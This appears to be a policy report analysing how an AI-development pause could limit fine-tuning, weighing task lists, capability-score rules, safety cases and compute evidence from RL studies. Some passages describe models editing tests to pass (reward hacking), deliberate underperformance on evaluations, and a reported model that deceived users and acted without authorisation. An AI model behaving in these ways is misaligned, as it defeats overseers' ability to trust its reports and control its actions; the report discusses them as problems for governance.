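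Limits like these would do little to stop capabilities from improving. OpenAI considers the live internet unnecessary for training and for most evaluation, so a model can presumably keep getting better at coding, or at hacking, in a well-sealed offline environment. To prevent that, a pause would have to ban training on coding tasks itself, even where it poses no risk of the model escaping.

### Relabelling and mixed datasets

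The simplest way to get around a list of purposes is to describe the project differently. Model B's developer could describe Request 3 as teaching the model to find and repair security flaws, which is real safety work. But finding a flaw is also much of the work of exploiting it. The AI Futures Project expects regulators to struggle with distinctions like this, because companies know far more about their own research than a regulator does and most research probably mixes safety with capabilities.

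An inspector could judge a training run by what it rewards instead of by its stated purpose. In RL, the scoring program largely shows what the run trains. If it rewards code that passes tests, the run is coding practice, whatever the developer calls it. In supervised fine-tuning, the inspector would look at the training examples. This takes a lot of access to code and data, but it gives the inspector better evidence than the developer's stated intent.

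The AI Futures Project would drop the purpose test and rely on its proposed requirement that companies publish their safety research. Researchers could ask outside auditors to let them withhold details, such as code that reveals a model's architecture, but the auditors would make sure any capability gains were disclosed.

Requiring companies to publish their research slows competition, but it is a poor fit for a pause, which is meant to stop everyone's models from improving. A published method for making models better at coding would help every developer willing to break the rules. The AI Futures Project also says that a company may avoid using its best code in research it has to publish, which would make the research less useful. It suggests starting with about 5% of compute for this research, which would be tolerable even if companies used all of it to improve capabilities. So the publication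 rule still relies on a compute limit.

Mixed datasets are harder to police than false labels. Request 2 would train a model on 2 billion tokens of text in a new language. If a tenth of that were programming tutorials and worked solutions, the model would train on 200 million tokens of coding material, more than the 150 million tokens in the whole refusal fix. The developer might not have intended this, since a broad sample of the web in any widely used language will include some programming.

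A rule could cap barred material at, say, 1% of the tokens. That would allow 20 million tokens in a run on one language but a billion in a run on fifty, so the developer could include more coding material by adding languages. A fixed number of tokens for the whole pause would prevent this, but it would have to be low because small amounts of well-chosen data can sometimes matter a lot.

### Lists that age

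Any list of tasks drawn up at the start of a pause will become outdated. If a treaty bans certain tasks and allows everything else, a dangerous kind of training that nobody thought of is legal until someone adds it to the list. A treaty that allows only listed tasks makes the new kind illegal from the start, but harmless new uses also have to wait for approval. Scher and colleagues cite the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946 as a precedent for the stricter approach. It restricted all information about making atomic weapons by default and left it to a commission to release what was safe. For a pause that could last decades, a list of allowed tasks seems the better default, especially for large runs.

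Their draft has a gap, though, because the provision on the director's emergency powers covers the FLOP thresholds, the size of chip cluster that needs monitoring and the boundaries of restricted research, but does not mention the whitelist. If an approved method turned out to be dangerous, the body could order a halt to the affected class of training runs once monitoring showed worrying capabilities. It could also propose removing the method from the list, but either the United States or China could veto the change. Runs below 10^22 FLOP would not be monitored, so the body would not get this warning from them.

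Lists can become outdated within weeks. In August 2026, OpenAI required its new monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools in RL or evaluations. Once it judged that Astra might have critical hacking skills, it extended the requirement to every use of Astra with tools. Two rival governments probably couldn't revise their rules that quickly.

### Model B's three requests under a list

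A pause could allow fine-tuning for safety fixes and new languages but ban training on agentic coding, in which the model writes, runs and corrects code over many steps on its own.

| | Decision | What an inspector would have to check |
|---|---|---|
| Request 1: refusal fix | Yes | Whether the examples teach only refusals, and where they came from |
| Request 2: new language | Yes | How much programming or other barred material is in the text |
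| Fifty languages | Yes | The same, for 100 billion tokens |
| Request 3: RL on coding | No, at any size | Whether the developer is doing it under another name |

This approach comes closer to what supporters of a pause would want than any of the ceilings did. Cutting Request 3 to 195,000 tasks or splitting it into thirteen runs no longer helps the developer. But the inspector now has to judge every run, including those that use little compute, whereas a ceiling required only addition.

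The refusal fix isn't entirely safe either. Developers often want to correct too many refusals as well as too few. If some of the 50,000 examples show Model B helping with security questions it used to turn down, the training could bring out skills that the refusals had been hiding. An inspector could reasonably allow examples that add refusals and ask the developer to submit a separate request for any that remove them.

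Medical use is another popular candidate for an exemption, but it has a similar problem. According to gentic.news, an OpenAI study found that training on health data alone also changed results on tests outside health.

A fourth request would be the hardest. Suppose Model B has learned to cheat on programming tasks, for example by editing the tests so that its faulty code passes. This is a real safety problem. Anthropic found that environments which reward cheating contribute disproportionately to misbehaviour in its models, and OpenAI responded to its own incident partly by training models not to exploit weaknesses in the programs that score them. Coding tasks are the natural place to teach Model B not to cheat at coding, so the fix is both safety work and agentic coding.

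A drafter could allow the run if the scoring program rewarded only honest behaviour, whether or not the code worked. Model B might then learn to give up on every task, since it can't cheat on a task it doesn't attempt. To prevent that, the developer would want some reward for solving the task, which is capability training. The developer could use only problems that Model B already solves reliably without cheating, so that training taught it little about programming, but the model also has the least reason to cheat on those problems.

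## A rule that measured capabilities may not rise

Under a capability rule, an inspector would look only at the change in Model B's test scores, and wouldn't have to decide whether teaching the model not to cheat is safety work or coding practice.

Scher and colleagues write that they "would prefer to limit training based on the capabilities of the trained system," but they settled for compute as a substitute.

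The case for the rule is that it limits what a pause is meant to stop. It allows almost any amount of safety training, because teaching a model to refuse requests doesn't teach it new skills. Ten years of weekly refusal fixes, which would nearly exhaust a FLOP cap, should barely move Model B's scores. Like a task limit, the rule still works as algorithms improve, because a method that produced the same gain in coding with less compute would raise the score just as much. Developers couldn't get around it by relabelling the run or paying a contractor to generate the rollouts, since neither would change the scores.

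Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, sees a further advantage in directly banning dangerous abilities, such as a model copying itself without help or carrying out cyberattacks at a certain level. Governments might never need to relax such a ban. A compute limit is a proxy, so they need some way to decide when they can safely raise it. A rule that holds each model at its present level has the same problem, because that level is where models happened to be when the pause began, and governments would still have to decide when to let it rise.

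### The rule written out

In its simplest form, the rule is

S(fine-tuned model) − S(base model) ≤ m

where S is the best score that testers can get from a model on a specified test, and m is the margin. Suppose Model B scores 60 out of 100 on a coding test and the margin is 2 points. A fine-tuned version may then score up to 62. The margin can't be zero, because scores vary a little from one test to the next and even harmless training has small side effects.

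Subtracting the base model's score from the fine-tuned model's score is easy, but drafters have to decide what the test covers, how hard the testers try to bring out the model's capabilities, and which model counts as the base.

### One index or separate tests

A single number would be simplest to write into a treaty. The AI Futures Project suggests something like the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one score. But a large rise in one skill can look small in a combined score. If an index were the plain average of five tests and Model B gained 10 points on the cyberattack test alone, the index would rise by 2, which is within the margin. The developer could also train the model to do worse at translation to cancel out part of the rise. A harmless gain can also use up the margin, since a 10-point improvement in translation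 would raise the index by 2 as well. Epoch's method is more elaborate than an average, but any single figure has this weakness to some degree.

Separate tests for each dangerous domain, such as cyberattacks, biology and AI research, avoid the problem if a model has to pass all of them. Model B could then learn fifty languages without reaching the limit. But each extra test adds another chance of a false alarm, and the rule would not limit skills that nobody thought to test. Finke adds that no one has yet specified capability levels in a way that withstands deliberate gaming, and that governments may disagree about which skills are valuable enough to leave unrestricted. Coding is the obvious example, as it is probably the most profitable thing these models do.

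OpenAI prefers another single number, perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A perplexity of 8 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens, so lower is better. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, calls perplexity the company's "closest approximation of model IQ" and proposes it, alongside other evaluations, as the basis for capability thresholds shared across the industry. Developers could pass each threshold once they had shown that their safeguards were good enough, so the plan would set conditions on progress rather than pause it.

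Perplexity would be a poor limit on fine-tuning. Pretraining improves it directly, but RL rewards solved tasks, so Request 3 could raise Model B's coding score a lot while leaving its perplexity unchanged or even worse. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report that draws on TechCrunch, says that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that the measure misses gains from step-by-step reasoning and that figures from different companies are hard to compare. The difficulty of comparing companies matters less here, because a capability rule compares a model with its own earlier version.

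### How hard the testers try

A model's score depends on its prompts, its tools and how long it may think. Elicitation is the work of getting the best performance out of a model. Suppose testers get 60 from Model B with a plain prompt, but 66 when it can run its own code and think for longer. If they use the better setup only on the fine-tuned version and it scores 67, the rise looks like 7 points when training added only 1. The opposite mistake benefits the developer, because testing the base model thoroughly and the new one carelessly can hide a real rise. The rule therefore has to specify the same tools, number of attempts and thinking time for both.

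After Request 1, Model B will refuse more of the questions on a cyberattack test and score lower, though it knows as much as before. A developer could add refusals and hacking skill in the same run and show no rise. To compare the two models' capabilities, testers need versions of both with the refusals removed.

A company might also train a model to do badly on tests. The AI Futures Project thinks testers could probably detect this by fine-tuning the model on the tested tasks, which should bring back any hidden skill, and by having AI auditors search the company's research for training that taught the model to underperform. Fine-tuning is already an accepted part of testing. According to *openai preparedness framework*, a summary posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, OpenAI's first safety framework called for fine-tuning models on dangerous skills before testing them.

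However, if testers may train the base model as much as they like, its best obtainable score includes everything that fine-tuning could add. No fine-tuned version can exceed that score, so the rule would permit any fine-tuning. To avoid this, drafters would have to give testers the same fixed training budget for both models, say 10^20 FLOP, which means that even a pure capability rule needs a small compute limit in its definition.

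Elicitation also improves with time. In the blog commentary *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, thezvi argues that no team of testers can draw out everything that internet users will find once a model is public. A score from the first day of a pause is therefore probably too low. Three years later, better software for running AI agents might raise the untouched base model's score from 60 to 68. If the treaty had fixed the baseline at 60, a fine-tuned version scoring 69 would appear to have gained 9 points, although only one came from training.

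A fairer rule would compare each new version with the base model rather than with a fixed score. Inspectors would keep a sealed copy of the base model and retest it beside each new version, with the same up-to-date methods. The sealed copy would also let them replace a test that had leaked. But what people can do with Model B would still have risen by 8 points during the pause, and no limit on fine-tuning can prevent that.

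### A fixed baseline or a moving one

If each approved version becomes the base for the next comparison, small rises add up. The table shows Model B after a series of runs that each add 2 points, the most the margin allows.

| Run | Score | Rise since the last version | Rise since the first day | Moving baseline | Fixed baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62 | 2 | 2 | Allowed | Allowed |
| 2 | 64 | 2 | 4 | Allowed | Breach |
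| 5 | 70 | 2 | 10 | Allowed | Breach |
| 10 | 80 | 2 | 20 | Allowed | Breach |

After ten runs, the model has gained 20 points without breaking the rule. A moving baseline limits only how fast capabilities grow. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested that developers might agree to limit the growth of frontier capability "to a certain rate per year". For a pause, the baseline has to stay at the level measured on the first day.

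Under a fixed baseline, a developer that has used up the margin can breach the rule by accident. If Model B already scores 62, a later refusal fix that raises its score to 62.3 puts it in breach. The developer could return to the sealed base model and reapply all the approved fixes without the run that raised the score, but it would be wiser not to use up the margin on small gains.

Drafters must also choose between one ceiling for everyone and a separate baseline for each model. With a common ceiling at the level of the best model, weaker developers could use fine-tuning to catch up, and the pause would end with more companies at the frontier. Separate baselines would keep weaker developers behind. Finke puts Chinese models about seven months behind American ones, so China would have good reason to object to them.

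### Using capability to steer other limits

The AI Futures Project would use test scores to adjust its proposed compute shares, rather than as a limit in themselves. If the scores of companies' internal models rose too fast, the government might, for example, raise the share for customers from 70% to 80%. A company would then lose some research compute for a while if a measurement was wrong, which is much less serious than being wrongly found to have broken a treaty. The group wants some of the benchmarks to be private so that companies can't train for them.

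Another of its options would let companies use AI to automate their own AI research only if the model scored below a set level on the index or, in a simpler version, had finished training at least nine months earlier. Fine-tuning would presumably restart the nine months, which would give companies a reason not to fine-tune the models they use for research.

### Breakout time

Another proposal, published in September 2026, would set the permitted level by breakout time, the time a skilled and well-funded team would need to get from that level to dangerous capability. The approach follows the nuclear deal that was meant to keep Iran at least a year away from a bomb. The minimum for AI would be two to three years, because estimates are so uncertain that a planned three years might turn out to be one. An AI would count as dangerous if it could improve itself without human help or enable an attack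 with biological weapons.

This makes the margin easier to interpret than a number of points. Suppose that the dangerous level is 90 on the same scale as before and that a secret project could gain 10 points a year. Model B, at 60, is three years from that level. A 2-point rise would cut the warning time by about ten weeks, and the drift to 80 in the table would leave only one year. The real loss would probably be greater, since a better model also helps its owners build the next one faster. Breakout time also depends on chips, so governments could allow a more capable model if they allowed each company less hardware.

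Both inputs to the calculation are guesses, however, because nobody knows where the dangerous level lies on any existing test or how fast a hidden project would move. The proposal's author believes that fully self-improving AI is only one or two years away at the current pace, which already misses the target, and leans towards destroying the weights of the strongest existing models. Model B might then have to be destroyed too, in which case there would be no need to decide how to fine-tune it.

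### Finding out too late

A capability rule still has the timing problem that led Scher and colleagues to choose compute. By the time a test shows that a model is too capable, someone could steal it or the model itself could do harm. Supporters of a capability rule can respond by proposing tests during training, approval in stages, a power to stop a run, and deletion of the weights.

The MIRI draft already lets its technical body ask for checkpoints from the runs it monitors and order a pause. Whether this works depends on when the testers look. Suppose that Request 3 would raise Model B's coding score by 12 points in total and that, as in the chess experiments, each tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount, here 3 points. The score would then rise like this:

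| FLOP spent | Share of the run | Rise in coding score |
|---|---|---|
| 1.28 × 10^19 | 0.01% | 0 |
| 1.28 × 10^20 | 0.1% | 3 |
| 1.28 × 10^21 | 1% | 6 |
| 1.28 × 10^22 | 10% | 9 |
| 1.28 × 10^23 | 100% | 12 |

With ten evenly spaced checkpoints, the first test would come after 10% of the compute, when the model had already gained 9 points. It would already have passed the 2-point margin at about 6 × 10^19 FLOP, a third of what the refusal fix uses. Testing each time the compute doubles would work much better, because each doubling adds only about 0.9 points. These numbers are invented, and a real run could stall and then jump, but early gains are a serious problem for any schedule of evenly spaced tests.

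The run would also have to wait for the test results. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, 1,000 H100s would finish all of Request 3 in about 36 hours, while a thorough test of long coding tasks could easily take days. So testing at checkpoints requires approval in stages, and the developer may not continue training until the latest checkpoint has passed.

OpenAI has used stages for its own purposes. While it held back its largest RL run, it went ahead with smaller runs to gather evidence for the large one, according to a company statement in Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that a model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before it reaches customers. The smaller runs are the more useful precedent for a capability rule,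 because the release reviews come after the model has been trained.

The power to stop a run is most useful when it covers a whole class of runs, as it does in the draft. If Model B's coding run produced an unexpected jump, the technical body could stop similar runs elsewhere before they got that far. Companies can respond quickly to some problems. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's internal monitoring aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing, and that teams are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. But this monitoring is for detecting misbehaviour, such as attempts to get around safeguards, which is easier to spot in a few minutes than a general gain in skill.

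Stopping a run leaves the last checkpoint on the developer's disks, and the draft's article on training doesn't require anyone to delete it. Companies are reluctant to discard expensive work. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI dropped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model deceived users and did things they hadn't authorised. The company still hopes to put the same base model through more RL.

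A developer loses less by deleting a fine-tuned version, because it keeps the model it started from. Deletion also achieves less, because anyone who still has the base model, the tasks and the training code can repeat Request 3 in a day and a half. To prevent that, the deletion order would have to cover the code and data as well, or a task limit would have to forbid the run.

With tests at every doubling, the timing objection is much weaker for fine-tuning than for training a new model. It remains strong where the base model is already close to a dangerous level, because the model might pass that level before the next test. It also applies to all unmonitored runs. On the invented curve, a developer who stopped just short of 10^22 FLOP, where the draft's monitoring begins, would gain nearly 9 of the 12 points without any outside test. A capability rule would need testing to start at a much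 lower level of compute, perhaps 10^19 or 10^20 FLOP, which would bring in many small projects.

### Judging risk directly

The AI Futures Project calls compute shares, capability measurements and limits on AI-run research "imperfect proxies" for the risk of catastrophe. GPT-6.1 Astra, which was more deceptive than its predecessor, is evidence for this view. A model can become more deceptive, and so more dangerous, while its capability scores stay the same, and a rule against rising capabilities would still allow it.

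The group's preferred regime would give several outside assessors the same access as a company's employees. Each would estimate the chance that the company's work over a coming period leads to an irreversible AI takeover, and the government would require the weighted average of these estimates to stay below a limit. Companies could lower their estimated risk by using safer but more expensive methods, or by withdrawing a model that misbehaved.

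Its example limit is a 1% risk of takeover per month for each company. This is meant for a short and very dangerous period, in which the group supposes that unrestrained development would carry a 75% chance of takeover and that good regulation might cut this to 40%. The limit would be far too high for a long pause, since 1% a month adds up to about a 70% chance over ten years for one company alone. Keeping the total to 1% over twenty years would require a monthly limit about 240 times smaller, and assessors probably could not tell a risk that small from one ten times larger.

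A safety case avoids the need for a precise number. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) also applies them to decisions about development, including fine-tuning. OpenAI says in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. It treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star", because each new level of capability brings complexity that makes the rigour of aviation or nuclear power hard to match.

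A safety case might handle Model B's cheating problem better than a score would. The developer could argue that a model that no longer fakes its results is safer even if it also codes slightly better. But someone has to judge that argument. The AI Futures Project expects companies to press assessors to find their models safe, and it warns that a hostile government could use subjective assessments to punish a company it disliked. These problems would be worse between rival governments. Finke observes, in discussing when to relax an agreement, that more accurate conditions are generally harder to verify, and the same seems true here. In a pause, a safety case makes more sense as an extra requirement for large runs than as a replacement for a limit that both sides can check.

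### Model B's three requests under a capability rule

The table assumes separate tests for dangerous skills, a 2-point margin and a baseline fixed on the first day.

| | Decision | What the result depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Request 1: refusal fix | Yes | Whether scores stay level once testers remove the refusals |
| Request 2: new language | Yes | Whether programming text in the data raises the coding score |
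| Fifty languages | Yes | The same |
| Request 3: RL on coding | May start, but must stop at a rise of 2 points | Whether the tests come early enough |

Using a single index could reverse the decision on the fifty languages, because better translation alone might use up the margin. For Request 3, the developer could lawfully keep a version that had gained up to 2 points, which a ban on coding runs would not allow.

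Under this rule, measured scores decide whether the cheating fix is allowed. Suppose 8 of Model B's 60 points come from solutions that passed only because the model edited the tests. If the fix ended the cheating and also taught the model some real programming, its score might fall to 55, which looks like a loss of 5 points. Testers who counted cheated solutions as failures for both versions would see a rise from 52 to 55, which exceeds the margin. The developer could then reduce the reward for solving tasks and try again, and an inspector would not have to decide whether the run was really meant to improve safety.

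## How much capability a small compute budget buys

A compute ceiling is useful only if the fine-tuning that makes a model more dangerous takes more FLOP than the fine-tuning a pause is meant to allow. Since 2023, researchers have measured in several ways how much capability fine-tuning adds for a given amount of compute. Some got large gains with less than a thousandth of the pretraining compute, while others found diminishing returns as they used more.

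### Gains priced in pretraining compute

Fine-tuning methods are hard to compare because they improve scores on different tests. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain et al., 2023) compares them by estimating how much extra pretraining would have produced the same improvement. Suppose a model pretrained with 10^24 FLOP scores 50 on a test, and 60 after fine-tuning. If a model without fine-tuning would need 5 × 10^24 FLOP of pretraining to score 60, the fine-tuning has a compute-equivalent gain of 5.

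"AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining" (Davidson et al., 2023) reviews published results for a range of techniques applied after pretraining. It estimates how much more pretraining compute would be needed to improve performance by the same amount as each technique. Most techniques were equivalent to more than a 5-fold increase and some to more than a 20-fold increase, while the fine-tuning typically took less than 1% of the pretraining compute.

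Toolformer's developers started with GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and taught it to use a calculator, a search engine, a calendar and a few other tools. They trained it for 2,000 steps on batches of 128 texts, each 1,024 tokens long, or 262 million tokens in total. By the usual formula (6 × parameters × tokens), that took 9.4 × 10^18 FLOP, or 0.06% of the 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP used to pretrain GPT-J. The fine-tuned model beat GPT-3, which took 20 times as much compute to train as GPT-J, on factual, mathematical and date-related questions. It got no better at translation, although one of its tools was a translator.

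| Technique | Fine-tuning compute, share of pretraining | Compute-equivalent gain | Cost of running the model afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT: answers questions with a web browser | about 0.01% | over 13 on question answering | unchanged |
| Verifier: a second model picks the best of 100 answers | about 0.05% | over 26 on a maths test | 200 times |
| Toolformer | about 0.1% | over 20 on some tests, none on translation | unchanged |
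| InstructGPT: learns from human demonstrations and preferences | about 0.3% | over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many other tests | unchanged |
| Training on cleaned scientific text | about 10% | about 5 in science, over 67 in maths | unchanged |

These ratios are easy to misread because a calculator makes a model better at arithmetic, whereas 20 times more pretraining would make it better at nearly everything. The very large figure for InstructGPT probably reflects how badly a raw text predictor follows instructions. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and don't have much confidence in any single figure. The results are also old, and developers now routinely build most of these techniques into their models, so Model B would already have had those gains before the pause.

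### What DeepSeek-R1 and s1 cost

The best-documented case of a large gain from RL is R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek describes in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek started with the raw pretrained version of its V3 model, which has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the formula, pretraining took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek skipped supervised fine-tuning and used RL on maths, coding and logic problems with checkable answers. Each of the 10,400 training steps used 32 questions with 16 rollouts per question. The model was rewarded for correct answers and for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format.

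DeepSeek's model improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong secondary-school students. Its score reached 86.7% when it tried each problem 16 times and DeepSeek took the most common answer.

How much compute reinforcement learning (RL) adds to training depends on whether one counts chip time or arithmetic operations. DeepSeek's RL run for R1-Zero used 512 H800 chips for about 198 hours, or roughly 101,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour). *LLMs4All* (2025), a survey of language models, reports that training V3 took 2,048 of the same chips 55 days, or 2.7 million GPU-hours. Measured in chip time, R1-Zero's RL therefore added about 3.7% to V3's training compute.

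The FLOP count is probably much lower. The run produced 10,400 × 512 = 5.3 million rollouts. DeepSeek puts their length at hundreds to thousands of tokens. If the average was 5,000, which is a guess, the run processed 27 billion tokens. Counting the rollouts, the weight updates and the reference copy that DeepSeek used, this comes to

10 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (2.7 × 10^10) ≈ 10^22 FLOP

or 0.3% of the pretraining. Chips do far less arithmetic per hour when they generate text token by token than when they train on it, which would explain most of the gap between the two percentages. Even if every rollout had run to the maximum length DeepSeek allowed, the formula gives only 7.8 × 10^22 FLOP. So the 10^23 limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would probably have allowed the whole run, subject to inspectors' approval.

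*s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used far less compute. The team started with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a 32-billion-parameter model that had already been through ordinary fine-tuning. They collected 59,000 questions, had a Google model write out its reasoning on each, and selected 1,000 that were difficult, varied and well formatted. Supervised fine-tuning on these took 26 minutes on 16 H100s.

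That is 6.9 GPU-hours, or 2.5 × 10^19 FLOP at the speed Scher and colleagues assume for an H100 (about 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP an hour). The true figure is probably lower because chips rarely reach that speed. Muennighoff and colleagues don't give the base model's pretraining compute, but they put its pretraining data in the trillions of tokens. Pretraining on one trillion tokens would have taken 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, so the fine-tuning used at most about 0.013% as much compute as pretraining. At ten trillion tokens, the share would be a tenth of that.

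| | AIME 2024 | MATH500 (contest maths) | GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 26.7% | 84.0% | 49.0% |
| After 1,000 examples | 50.0% | 92.6% | 56.6% |
| With longer thinking forced as well | 56.7% | 93.0% | 59.6% |

The AIME set has only 30 problems, and the model went from solving 8 of them to 15, and then to 17. Each problem is worth 3.3 percentage points, so small differences in score could easily be chance, but a gain of seven problems, along with gains on two larger tests, is unlikely to be luck.

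The 7 GPU-hours exclude the compute used to produce the data. Google had already trained the teacher model, the researchers paid for 59,000 of its answers, and they used other models to filter the questions. A ceiling that counted the teacher's output would include part of this compute, though generating 59,000 answers is a small job for a large company.

Small RL projects have become cheap too. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists costs for such projects. One team trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 32 H100s for about two days, which would cost around $4,000 at April 2026 rental prices. Another reported using 3,800 hours on older A100 chips, at a cost of about $4,500. At the chip speed the treaty assumes, the two-day run used at most 5.5 × 10^21 FLOP, too little to need approval under the draft. Model B is 50 times larger, so processing the same number of tokens with it could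 take up to 2.7 × 10^23 FLOP, which would exceed the 10^23 limit.

### Where the returns flatten

The most careful evidence on diminishing returns comes from Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, who spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on RL experiments, mostly with a model of 8 billion parameters practising maths problems. They kept back 1,000 problems and recorded what share of them the model solved as training went on. The results follow an S-shaped curve:

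gain at compute C = total possible gain × 1 / (1 + (M / C)^B)

M is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve climbs. The formula's ceiling is the score the run approaches however long it continues. In the fit to the longest run, of 100,000 GPU-hours, M is 10,909 GPU-hours, B is 1.70 and the ceiling is 64.5% of problems solved. Those values give the following progress.

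| GPU-hours spent | Share of the total possible gain |
|---|---|
| 5,000 | 21% |
| 10,000 | 46% |
| 20,000 | 74% |
| 50,000 | 93% |
| 100,000 | 98% |

Going from 10,000 to 20,000 GPU-hours produced more than a quarter of the total gain, while going from 50,000 to 100,000 produced about a twentieth. The researchers predicted the second half of the run from the first half, and the model's scores followed the prediction closely. They also tried the kind of formula that fits pretraining, in which returns shrink but the total gain has no built-in limit. It predicted that the model would eventually solve every problem, which was clearly wrong.

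Gains from RL on a given set of tasks level off early, so a compute ceiling may do little to limit them. In the researchers' smaller standard runs, 1,000 steps took about 1,500 GPU-hours, and the model reached half of its total gain at about 2,500 GPU-hours. With 768 rollouts per step and at most 16,384 tokens per rollout, reaching that point took no more than 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP. Assuming the model was pretrained on 10 trillion tokens, that is at most 0.3% of its pretraining compute. By 16,000 GPU-hours, the model had made 97% of its total gain with at most 1.8% of its pretraining compute. A ceiling of 10% would never have limited these runs.

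Larger runs still reached higher ceilings in this work. Bigger batches raised the ceiling from 61% to 64.5%, but the model needed about four times as much compute to get halfway to it. Doubling the rollout length had a similar effect. A larger model, with 17 billion active parameters, had a ceiling of 71% and passed the small model's score with a sixth of the RL compute. This agrees with Shen and colleagues' chess experiments, in which models with more pretraining gained more from RL.

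AI companies expect large RL runs to be worth the money. Khatri and colleagues note that OpenAI increased its RL compute more than tenfold between o1 and o3, and that xAI made a similar increase between Grok 3 and Grok 4. If the gains from all RL levelled off at 2% of pretraining compute, that money would be wasted. More likely, the companies keep adding new kinds of tasks and longer ones, so that the model starts improving on new tasks before its gains on the old ones level off.

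### Cheap first steps and expensive later ones

These results are compatible because the experiments started from models at different stages of training. R1-Zero began as a raw text predictor that had never practised solving problems step by step, and s1 began as an ordinary assistant that had not learned to reason at length. Khatri and colleagues measured how much was left to gain after thousands of GPU-hours of practice on one kind of problem. Early gains take little compute, but later gains on the same tasks take much more.

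When the s1 team fine-tuned on all 59,000 examples instead of 1,000, the run took 394 GPU-hours instead of 7, and the resulting model did not do clearly better. Its AIME score was 3.3 points higher, or one problem, with a margin of error from 13 points worse to 20 points better. A model of the same size that DeepSeek fine-tuned on 800,000 examples from R1 scored 72.6%, so more data can help a lot. But the first 1,000 examples added 23 points on AIME, and increasing the number to 800,000 added at most another 23.

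DeepSeek's later work on R1 itself is a more direct test, because it shows what happens when a developer applies RL to a model that has already had plenty of it. R1 went through two rounds of supervised fine-tuning and two of RL, and DeepSeek tested the model after each. The first round of RL raised the AIME score from 59.0% to 74.0%. The second raised it from 78.1% to 79.8%, a gain of less than one problem out of 30. DeepSeek calls the second round's gains in maths and coding marginal and attributes this to the earlier RL.

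Coding was a partial exception. The same second round raised R1's rating on Codeforces, a programming contest site, from 1746 to 2029, a bigger rise than in the first round. The second round lasted only 1,700 steps. If DeepSeek kept the first round's batch size, as it did most of its settings, the formula gives at most about 10^22 FLOP, or 0.3% of V3's pretraining compute. Later gains can evidently still take little compute when a skill has room to improve.

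How much a small compute budget can improve a model depends on what fine-tuning does, and researchers disagree about this. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that models can already reason after pretraining, and that their 1,000 examples only activate this ability. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) draws the same conclusion from their s1 result, and *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* argues that RL selects among things a model can already do. DeepSeek's account of V3 is consistent with this. V3's pretraining data contained a lot of maths and code, so the model could already produce plausible solutions, and RL picked out the good ones.

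Others have found signs that RL can add new abilities. Khatri and colleagues describe ProRL, a project that gave a model of only 1.5 billion parameters 16,000 GPU-hours of RL. The trained model reportedly used strategies beyond what the original could do, and it matched much larger models on some tests. In the chess experiments, too, RL brought out correct moves that the models had almost never played before. Those moves may not have been entirely new to the models, though, and it may be impossible to draw a sharp line between a skill a model uses once in 10,000 attempts and one it doesn't have.

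If fine-tuning only brings out latent skill, a low compute cap won't stop developers from bringing it out, but pretraining limits how much there is, and a heavily tuned model may have little left. Governments should then worry most about the skills latent in the base model when the pause begins. If RL builds new skill, gains could continue for as long as developers can think of tasks, but a cap would limit them, so governments should worry most about the total compute spent after the pause begins.

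Model B's developer has already done a great deal of RL, so more practice on familiar coding problems might add little. But suppose the developer had left biology out of that RL because of the danger. The model would know a lot of biology from pretraining but would have had no practice at solving biology problems, which is roughly where V3 was in maths before R1-Zero. The most dangerous subject would then be the one where the model could improve with the least compute. Nobody seems to have measured this at the frontier, but the possibility is a strong reason to combine a compute ceiling with a ban on training for particular tasks.

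### What better methods do to a ceiling

The threefold yearly fall in required compute that Scher and colleagues cite mostly describes pretraining, so it doesn't measure how quickly a given amount of fine-tuning compute becomes more useful. The evidence on fine-tuning consists of individual improvements, some of them very large.

The s1 paper reports roughly the same scores from fine-tuning on 1,000 carefully selected questions as on 59,000, using about a 56th of the compute. Fine-tuning on 1,000 questions picked at random from those that had passed the quality checks gave an AIME score of only 36.7%, against 50.0% for the careful selection. A FLOP count can't distinguish between the two 1,000-question runs, even though the careful selection produced more than twice the gain.

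Khatri and colleagues' curve also separates two kinds of progress that an annual rate would combine. Most of the changes they tried helped the model approach the same ceiling faster, but a few raised the ceiling. In one setup, doing the model's final calculation in 32-bit numbers instead of a shorter format raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%, although it made little difference to the small model once they had combined it with their other improvements. Changing how they calculated the weight updates also raised the ceiling considerably.

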